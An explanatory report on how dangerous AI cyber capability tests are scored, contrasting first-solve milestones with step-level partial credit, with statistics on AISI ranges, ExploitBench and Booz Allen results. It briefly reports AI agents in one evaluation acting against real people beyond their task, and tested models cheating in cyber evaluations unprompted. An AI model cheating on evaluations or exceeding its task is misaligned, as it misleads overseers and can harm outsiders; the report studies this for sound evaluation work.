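# Binary Milestones and Partial Progress in Reporting Dangerous AI Capabilities

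## How dangerous capabilities are tested and reported

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as break into a company's computer network. The evaluator sets the system a task in a controlled environment, records what it does and reports the outcome to people deciding, for example, whether to release the system or how quickly to strengthen defences elsewhere. When the task is long, the evaluator can report either whether the system finished it or how far it got. Both reports can be accurate but give quite different impressions of the same system and of how suddenly a danger arrived.

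Cyber attacks are a useful case for comparing binary milestones with partial progress, because evaluators have published a lot about them and attackers already misuse AI to carry them out. The AI developer Anthropic based one report on how attackers use generally available models on 13,873 observations of malicious activity. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted security challenges, to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. That trial measured people using AI, but evaluators also test what an AI system can do without human help, and the reporting problem arises mostly in those tests.

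Testing also gives people time to prepare. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that in mid-2026 such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests. AISI does not promise that this gap will hold, but if it does, a result on a closed model today roughly predicts what anyone will be able to run without safeguards in about half a year.

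### Who runs the tests and who reads the results

Developers test their own models, some with dedicated teams. AISI has tracked cyber abilities since 2023, often with access to models before their release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The trade publication Executive Gov reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Private evaluators include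 Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests, and METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

Test results have several kinds of readers. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's purpose as helping governments prepare, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British authority that advises businesses. AISI published results from its hardest test on 1 December 2026, and the next day Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the NCSC's message that organisations must reassess their resilience now. Developers also read the results, since some have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will act.

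In the United States, some of the most important readers of capability test results rely on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. If a model meets the classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

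Everyone else relies on published summaries and on press accounts of them, which are usually shorter. In April 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, covered one AISI evaluation under the headline "Anthropic's Claude Mythos can autonomously hack corporate networks". AISI's claim was limited to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already had access. The article described the simulation, but its headline left out these qualifications, as headlines often do.

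### Agents, runs and budgets

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To attack a practice network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that repeatedly passes the model's output to tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to the model. The model and scaffold together make an agent. In AISI's tests, an agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it autonomously over many steps. A run is one attempt, which ends when the agent finishes, stops or uses up its allowance. Evaluators do several runs because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

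The allowance is usually a token budget. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and since the budget counts both, it serves as a measure of the computation the agent may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports budgets of 50 million tokens per run for AISI's short cyber tasks and 100 million for a long one. No current model can process that much text at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Testing becomes expensive because there are many tasks and each is repeated.

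Evaluators cap token budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. For years the cap hardly mattered, because older models lost track of what they were doing and gained little from extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that this had changed with models released from about November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Around 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The effect is starker on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could finish a 20-hour simulated attack on less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes on this task, even for models that were able to finish it.

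Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It covers the budget, the tools, the wording of the instructions and the number of tries. It can also include switching off safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on the American models they compared with a Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

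Full elicitation makes results harder to compare across models. An evaluator who tunes the set-up for each new model gets closer to its true ceiling but can no longer tell how much of a gain came from the model and how much from the tuning. AISI often chooses comparability. For its trend estimates on short tasks, it keeps a simple scaffold and a cap of only 2.5 million tokens, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues likewise treat their results as a conservative lower bound. More computation does not always help, though. On a set of medical questions, every model they tested levelled off within its usual budget. A failure in a test report can therefore reflect the model or the test, and a reader who does not know the budget is unlikely to be able to tell which.

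These tests carry risks of their own. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The evaluation comprised 122 runs by seven models, and AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of the work.

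### From short questions to long tasks

In 2023 a typical evaluation was a list of questions with a marking scheme. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved early to capture-the-flag challenges, which are borrowed from security competitions. The designer hides a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the agent has to find it. Grading is easy because a program only has to check whether the strings match. This was a big attraction for AISI, which may have only a short time with a model before its release.

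Scoring an agent only on whether it returned the flag was limiting because Ghanem's team also wanted to know how far it had got. They could score checkpoints within a challenge, or use an automatic grader to find where agents got stuck from the logs. But the challenges were small, typically a handful of machines that were all visible to one another, with few false trails and no one monitoring. Real intrusions involve a lot of patient exploration that Ghanem called "incredibly boring". He thought the bottlenecks for AI agents probably lay in this exploration, which designers leave out of puzzles for human players.

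The tests then began to get too easy for the models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also found signs that capture-the-flag tests were close to saturation, the point at which top scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models.

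High scores on short tasks don't show whether a model can carry them out in sequence. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* notes that a full offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. That seems backwards, at least for these models, because a test that hides their failure to combine skills should overstate what they can do. Whichever way the error runs, the remedy is to test the whole sequence.

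Evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attacks. Ranges take a lot of work to build, and Ghanem remarked that the people with the right skills are mostly busy defending real networks. In May 2026 AISI had two ranges and a suite of 96 short tasks, and it has said that it treats comparisons between models on the ranges as the weaker evidence.

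### The Last Ones

One of those two ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 hosts (individual computers and servers) across four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack consists of 32 ordered steps, which AISI groups into nine stages. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. McFadyen and colleagues state the agent's objective as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database, while AISI's summary for general readers describes the end point as full network takeover.

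The evaluators score each run by the number of steps the agent completes, but the agent never sees that score. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent could learn whether it had completed the whole task, but it received no signal of partial progress. Counting steps therefore does not make the task any easier.

Other features make the test easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the network during the test, and it lacks the defensive software that companies often install. The agent is not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. The designers also built in a route through the network, whereas a real network may not have one. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure whether it could have got in from outside. For these reasons, AISI has treated a completed run as evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended and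 vulnerable company systems, and has declined to say whether the same model could attack a well-defended one.

The Last Ones is no longer at the frontier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted route, in every completed run. The older range is still useful because AISI has run models on it from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to those of mid-2026, though not all at the same budget. The results cover both the long period when no model finished the range and the months when several did.

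### Two sentences about one test

The turning point in that record is a test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI ran the model ten times on The Last Ones (TLO). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it the "first model to solve TLO from start to finish", which it did in 3 of the 10 runs. The next sentence of the report gives its average across all ten runs as 22 of 32 steps.

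An end-to-end completion is a run in which the model reaches the final goal without human help. A binary milestone records only whether any run has ever done this. A task's first solve is the first time any model is recorded completing it. The average of 22 is an example of step-level partial credit, which scores how many steps the model passed, whether or not it finished.

AISI's sentences about the first solve and the average are both accurate and describe the same ten runs, but either one alone could mislead. Someone who read only that a model had completed the task for the first time in April might reasonably conclude that a new danger had appeared that month. The average instead suggests incremental progress, since it is six steps above the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, and someone who read only that figure might not guess that the new model had ever finished. It is hard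 to work out how a six-step gain and a first completion fit together, and whether anyone watching the step counts before April could have predicted the completion.

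## What a first end-to-end completion shows

The statement that Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones means that at least one of ten runs reached the protected database. The runs used the version of the model that AISI held in April, a standard scaffold and up to 100 million tokens each. The agent began inside the network but without login credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an article on the next model to finish.

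Every binary milestone of this sort is a yes if at least one of k runs reached the goal under a stated token budget, scaffold, model version and starting position, and a no otherwise. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of a yes is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The standard name for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) contrasts it with pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. For a model that finishes 30% of its runs, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 66%, while the chance that all three do is under 3%. A first solve is a pass@k result, but saying that a model "can hack a corporate network" suggests that it does so reliably, which is closer to pass^k.

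### The record on AISI's two ranges

The published results on The Last Ones in 2026 are as follows.

| Model | Result published | Runs that finished | Average steps (of 32) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, first result | Spring | 2 of 10 | about 22 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, later result | May | 3 of 10 | – | AISI |
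| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | July | none reported | 11 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July, updated August | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Strongest US models at that time | July, updated August | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

The zero for Claude Opus 4.6 is an inference from AISI's reports that the model had ten runs at the full budget and that no model finished before Mythos Preview. The strongest American models are unnamed, and UK AISI and CAISI give a single average for them. A dash marks an average that AISI published only as a line on a chart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from two completions to three between reports. AISI does not explain the change, and chance could easily account for a difference of one run.

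AISI's other range that spring was Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, and neither could GPT-5.5. Both models got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI warned that a model's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking such equipment. Someone who knew only that no model had completed Cooling Tower might have felt reassured about industrial sites, even though the runs hardly tested the models' ability to attack industrial equipment.

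By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and doubled the number of completions on The Last Ones. AISI commented that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". The model's public name had stayed the same, so a test result that gives only a model's name is incomplete.

### What ten runs can establish

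Ten runs are a small sample. Assuming a model has a fixed completion rate on a range, the table below shows the 95% exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for that rate given each result. The interval excludes a rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. The last column shows the chance that five runs picked at random from the ten would include at least one completion.

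| Completions in 10 runs | 95% interval for the completion rate | Chance of a yes from five of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | 92% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% | 100% |

With no completions in ten attempts, the upper limit on the true completion rate is the rate p at which (1 − p)^10 equals 0.025, or about 31%. Opus 4.6's record of no completions is therefore compatible with a true completion rate of 30%, which is the rate Mythos Preview achieved.

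Fisher's exact test gives the probability that all three completions would fall among Mythos Preview's runs by luck if the two models were equally good. There are 1,140 ways to choose three runs from the 20, and in 120 of them all three belong to Mythos Preview. The one-sided probability is therefore about 0.105, roughly twice the conventional cut-off of 0.05. A fourth completion by Mythos Preview would have lowered it to 0.043. If both models had kept up the same rates over 20 runs each, it would have been 0.010.

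The first solve need not have been a fluke. AISI's April comparison included six earlier models with at least some runs at the full budget, and none of those 40 runs finished. Mythos Preview finished three of its 10. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to finish, the probability of all three completions being Mythos Preview's would be about 0.006. But most of the six earlier models were weaker than Opus 4.6, so the calculation shows only that Mythos Preview was better at finishing than recent models as a group. The case that it was better than Opus 4.6 in particular depends on the six-step gap between their averages.

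Kimi K3 is the more awkward case because its results seem closer to those of Opus 4.6, which has not solved The Last Ones, than to those of the strongest American models, which have. The binary milestone still separates Kimi K3 from Opus 4.6, although the difference between one completion in ten and none is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.5). The difference between one completion and seven is significant (p = 0.010). Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is also close to Opus 4.6's 16 and far below the 28.5 averaged by the model with seven completions.

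The number of runs also affects when a first completion appears. A model that finishes 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one completion in 10 runs, 55% in 40 and 87% in 100. A completion stays on record, so the chance of having at least one can only rise as testing continues, even if the models stop improving. Similarly, an evaluator that tests 20 mediocre models instead of two will probably record a first completion earlier, and might then date the danger earlier purely because it did more testing.

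Too little testing can instead miss a completion that a model is capable of. AISI gave four of the models in its April comparison only five runs each at the full budget, and McFadyen and colleagues also used five runs per model. If UK AISI and CAISI had stopped after five runs with Kimi K3, they would have had an even chance of recording no completion. The oldest models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had runs of at most 10 million tokens, a third of the smallest budget on which any model has finished. They would almost certainly have failed with more tokens too, but their runs were too short to test this.

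An attacker can also make repeated runs. AISI paid about $85 for a full-length run of Opus 4.6, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500, and a completion rate of 2% is not very comforting if nothing stops the attacker from trying again. On a monitored network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who then make the next one harder. The formula for pass@k no longer applies in that case because the runs affect one another. The Last Ones has no defenders, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker would get a second try.

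### Budget, starting position and scaffold

More runs cannot make up for runs that are too short. AISI points out that an evaluator can use a given amount of computation on one long attempt or divide it among several shorter ones. On The Last Ones, no model AISI tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so dividing 100 million tokens into ten equal runs would have produced no completions. With all 100 million tokens in a single run, Mythos Preview had roughly a 30% chance of finishing.

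AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Even 100 million tokens constrained Mythos Preview, whose average was still rising when its runs hit the limit.

The effects of starting position and scaffold are clearest in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consulting firm Booz Allen. The firm tested 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, as autonomous attackers against a live corporate network, which it describes as defended. It divided the attack into seven stages, from scouting the network to taking full administrative control of it. To isolate what each model could do alone, the firm gave it its own machine, where it issued commands one at a time with no menu of tools and no additional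 scaffold. Each model started both with and without a stolen employee credential, and the firm repeated each combination of model and starting position.

Four models reached the final stage: Claude Mythos, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Only Claude Mythos did so without the credential, a single password. The number of models that completed the attack is therefore four or one, depending on whether runs with the password count. Booz Allen used the harder condition for its main finding, that 1 of the 18 models could carry out the whole attack.

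It also says that Claude Mythos took control "in every attempt" when it had the credential, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. The number matters because three successes in three attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and ten in ten with a rate as low as 69%.

Booz Allen then gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack harness, its term for a scaffold, and reports that the pair "rivaled" Claude Mythos. Claude Sonnet 5 was 15th in the main ranking. On its own, it had reached only the second of the seven stages, getting into the network. Constantin (2026) made the harness result the headline of *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

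The evidence for the harness result is thinner than for the ranking. Booz Allen gives no score or number of attempts for the combination and doesn't say whether it tested both starting positions, and "rivaled" could mean several things. Still, the result fits the firm's observation that most models working alone stalled short of full control, and that fairly simple software could close the gap for weaker ones. Booz Allen had not tried optimised harnesses on the Chinese or open-weight models, so the ranking shows only how far those models got unaided.

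A change of network can matter as much as a change of scaffold. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, while GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average. In Booz Allen's test, GLM-5.2 did better, reaching the final stage while Kimi K3 stopped one stage short. The set-ups differ in too many ways to say why, but finishing one network evidently doesn't mean a model will finish another.

Milletarì and Kundu's framework explains why repetition won't fix this. They model a benchmark as M tasks drawn from a wider population, with N runs on each. The variance of the average success rate is then

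(τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M,

where τ² measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. AISI could run The Last Ones a thousand times and learn that range's completion rate almost perfectly, and it would still have learned about one network.

Some models fail these tests because they refuse to take part. The 28 October update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covers 30 models and notes that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack where the firm lacked specially authorised access. Their lack of a completion is evidence about their safeguards and little else. By then three models had reached what the firm calls the autonomous frontier, and Claude Opus 5 had taken full control in every attempt from both starting positions. Booz Allen had predicted in early September that most models would reach that frontier within six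 months. Three of 30 is well short of most, though the six months end in March 2027.

### How much a completion proves

The best argument for reporting completions is that one success can refute the claim that a model can't do a task, which no number of failures can prove. Even a tiny sample is enough, since the interval for 3 of 10 is very wide but excludes zero, as does the interval for 1 of 10. Anyone whose plans depended on no model being able to finish The Last Ones had to change them in April, whatever the exact completion rate.

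The argument assumes that the success was genuine, which evaluators have to check. In July AISI disclosed that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI says that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive, but that the behaviour could lead evaluations to overstate what a model can do.

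These rates cover AISI's cyber tests in general, and they are no reason to discard the completions on The Last Ones. They do show that a binary milestone is vulnerable to a single false success, which can turn a no into a yes but barely changes an average over ten runs. Kimi K3's yes depends on a single run, while Mythos Preview's would be wrong only if all three of its completions were false. Evaluators can guard against this by reading the full record of any run that decides a milestone. Booz Allen took a related precaution by scoring its models from network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, ignoring what the models claimed to have done.

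A genuine success also proves only that the task was possible under the test conditions. The Last Ones has a planted route and no defenders, so completing it cannot show that a model would find its own way through a harder network such as AISI's later range, Zero Energy.

Completion is also attractive because it tests several abilities at once. To finish a 32-step attack, an agent needs the technical skill for each step and must keep track of a plan over many hours and recover from its own mistakes. When a run stalls, it is hard to tell which of these abilities was missing. AISI noted in the case of GLM-5.2 that the path of a run does not reveal whether the model lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long operation. A completed run shows that the agent had enough of both.

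A completion shows that the agent had enough memory and error recovery, but the agent includes the scaffold as well as the model. If Booz Allen's harness really did bring Claude Sonnet level with Claude Mythos, then ordinary software can supply some of both. That makes completion a better test of the whole system than of the model inside it. It also means that a developer cannot infer much about safety from its bare model's failures, because other people will add their own scaffolds.

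A test that counts only finished attacks can miss some of the danger. An attacker has to finish the attack to steal a company's data, but a person can complete the steps that the model doesn't. In Booz Allen's first test, 17 of the 18 models broke into the network, and the firm writes that completing the full attack "is not the threshold for danger", because a model that automates only part of an intrusion still saves an attacker time and expertise. Booz Allen works in cyber security and recommends that the government move faster on AI-enabled attack and defence, so it has some interest in setting the threshold low, but its reasoning is sound.

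How far the argument from harm holds therefore depends on the attacker. End-to-end completion is close to the right test for someone with no skills, who is stuck as soon as the agent is stuck. A skilled group can take over by hand wherever the agent stops, so what matters to them is which parts of the attack the agent can complete unaided. A yes-or-no result leaves that out.

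## What step-level partial credit shows

Evaluators can calculate step-level partial credit in several ways, which can give very different scores for the same run.

### Five scoring rules

Suppose a task has 32 ordered steps and would take a human expert 20 hours. The first 22 steps take 10 hours in total, and the last 10 take an hour each. The designer groups the steps into eight stages of four. An agent completes the first 22 steps and then gets stuck.

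Counting steps gives the run 22 out of 32. Counting completed stages gives it five out of eight, because the agent got only halfway through the sixth. Weighting each step by the time a human expert needs to complete it gives ten hours out of 20. An evaluator could also write a rubric, a list of achievements with points attached. If an attacker gains little until the end, the rubric might give five points for each of the first seven stages and 65 for the last, so this run would earn 25 out of 100.

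| Scoring rule | Run that stops after step 22 | Run that stops after step 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps passed | 69% | 97% |
| Stages completed | 63% | 88% |
| Steps weighted by human time | 50% | 95% |
| Rubric points | 25% | 35% |
| End-to-end completion | No | No |

The evaluator also has to decide how to combine runs. If the agent makes nine more runs and they all stop after step 12, its average falls to 13 steps, but the furthest step in any run is still 22. The average is a better guide to what a single attempt will achieve, while the furthest step is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. AISI's chart of open-weight models on The Last Ones plots averages over ten runs as lines, with shading from the worst run to the best and markers for the named stages.

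Rubrics suit tasks that have no natural sequence of steps. For example, in the medical benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues used, doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation, and a language model does the marking.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) provided an early design for partial credit in cyber tests. It broke each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks into a series of questions, the last of which asked for the flag. This produced three scores: whether the agent found the flag without the questions, whether it found the flag after working through them, and what share of the questions it answered correctly. In the paper's example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, so it scored 80% on a task it had finished. The questions also worked as hints, so the partial score came from an easier test than the unguided one.

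### ExploitBench's ladder

An exploit is a program that lets an attacker make use of a software flaw. Many benchmarks count an agent as successful if it merely crashes the flawed software. Lee and Brumley (2026) object that this leaves out the harder work that follows, so *ExploitBench* grades how far an agent gets through a series of successive steps.

Their benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The developers had already fixed all of them, and the agent receives the fix, which shows it where the flaw was. It can earn 16 yes-or-no flags, grouped into five stages:

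1. reaching the faulty code (two flags)
2. triggering the fault (three)
3. gaining some control inside the engine's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory (four)
4. extending that control outside the sandbox (five)
5. taking over the program and running code of its own (two).

A program checks every flag, so an agent cannot earn credit by claiming to have succeeded. For the upper three stages, the exploit has to pass the check under each of three sets of random conditions. The agent has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action, and keeps any flag it earns. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each flaw and counted a flag if any of the three runs earned it. The table gives some of their results as the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each point.

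| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the fault | Control inside sandbox | Control outside sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model except Mythos Preview scores zero in the last column. The models' scores differ in the earlier columns, but the ranking is not the same in every column. GPT-5.5 triggered more faults than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini gained control inside the sandbox on more of the flaws.

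UK AISI and CAISI used the same benchmark in July 2026 to compare two Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the top of the ladder on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average score as 76.2%.

According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark's public leaderboard uses the average fraction of flags earned across runs. By that definition, Kimi K3 earned about five of the 16 flags per flaw and GLM-5.2 about four. The same average of five could come from a model that triggered every fault and got no further, or from one that went well beyond that on some flaws and failed early on others.

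The scoring rule also gives a finished exploit all 16 flags, even if the agent never demonstrated some of them separately. If UK AISI and CAISI followed this rule, the 20 finished exploits account for about 49 of the strongest models' 76 points. Those models averaged about 54% on the other 21 flaws, which were presumably harder, so their lead over Kimi K3 did not come only from the bonus for finishing.

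Pooling runs can change a score as much as switching models does. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) gives both per-run and pooled scores for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, another open-weight model, on 21 of the flaws. In the best set-up tested, the model earned an average of 48% of the flags per run, but 67% of them in at least one of three runs.

### Scoring the difficulty of each step

SOLVE+, a scoring system from Irregular, rates a scenario's difficulty before anyone tests a model on it. The scale is based on human skill. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve scenarios scored up to 3.9, while scores from 4 to 6.9 require an experienced researcher and scores of 9 or higher require one of the very best.

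The designers first split the scenario into steps. They rate each step on five abilities, such as gathering information and staying hidden, and combine the ratings c₁ to c₅ as follows:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

The exponentials make the hardest ability dominate. A step rated 3.0 on one ability and 1.9 on another scores 3.2. Subtracting 4 ensures that abilities the step doesn't need add nothing to the score. The designers then combine the scores s₁ to sₙ of all n steps in the same way and add a sixth rating, for planning and coordination:

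scenario score = planning/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation based on the published methods of a Russian espionage group. The two hardest steps, the seventh and eighth, score 3.0 and 3.4, while the ninth scores only 0.8. With planning rated 4.2, the whole scenario scores 5.4. A newcomer could do any single step, but the complete operation requires an experienced researcher.

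The example also shows that a plain step count can be misleading. In the scenario formula, the hardest step contributes about 24 times as much as the ninth, and the two hardest together account for about half of the ten-step total. An agent that stalled just before those two would have passed 60% of the steps but done at most about half of the work as measured by the formula.

SOLVE+ rates scenarios rather than agents, so an evaluator still has to compare an agent's progress with the scenario's step scores. Irregular acknowledges that the ratings are also subjective, although it publishes reference tables and has colleagues review the scores. A more basic limitation is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. Irregular chose this because difficulty for models is a less established idea, but a step that is tedious for a person may be easy for a model, and vice versa.

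### What partial credit adds

Step counts can change while completions stay at zero. Someone who counts only finished exploits on ExploitBench would probably not consider Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 dangerous, but the eight-point gap between them shows that open-weight models were improving. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar result on harder tasks, where Kimi K3 had no verified solves but "made meaningful progress". A number would be more useful than that phrase because readers could compare it with the next model's.

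Step counts also give more information per run than completion alone. The difference in completed runs between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones was small enough that it could be luck, but their average step counts differed by six. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the individual runs vary. With a hypothetical standard deviation of five steps, a t-test on the averages would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.008. With a hypothetical standard deviation of eight, it would be about 0.055.

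Partial credit can also show where models fail. On ExploitBench, four of the eight public models could trigger faults but rarely got any further, and the other four mostly got stuck inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox on 21 flaws and went on to run its own code on 18 of them. A defender could conclude that the sandbox was the main barrier still stopping public models in May 2026. The Mythos Preview result suggests that little else would have stopped an agent that got past it, though this is evidence from only one model.

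### A trial in which completion and progress diverged

The two kinds of result can support different conclusions, as they did in a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025.

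The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The widest gap was 68.8% against 55.3% (one-sided p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher pass rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of one task.

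A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who passes a late step has normally passed the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead at the start of a task is likely to stay ahead for most of it. There were also only four tasks, and the same people attempted them all. Hong and colleagues allowed for the dependence between steps by modelling how far each participant got. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

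The completion result is weak for a different reason. So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it can't show that AI made no difference. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The most reasonable reading is that AI probably helped people get started and make progress, without yet producing more completions. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI would help today.

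### Unequal steps

Kimi K3 never reached the top of the ladder, while the strongest models reached it 20 times. The scores of 32% and 76% hide this difference and could suggest that Kimi K3 was almost halfway to matching those models at writing exploits.

Part of the problem is that some flags are very easy to get. The agent can see the fix, so it can find the faulty code mostly by reading that fix, and all nine of Lee and Brumley's models reached the code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Two flags out of 16 are worth 12.5%, so nearly every model starts from about that score. If Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both reached the code every time, they scored about 20 and 12 percentage points above this floor. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 would then be about two-thirds instead of one-third.

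The difficulty of the upper stages is harder to judge. Lee and Brumley write that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own averages do not support this. Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to extend it outside. Each average covers only the runs that reached that stage, which makes the later stages look easier than they are. Most of the other models never got out of the sandbox, so they have no turn counts for that stage.

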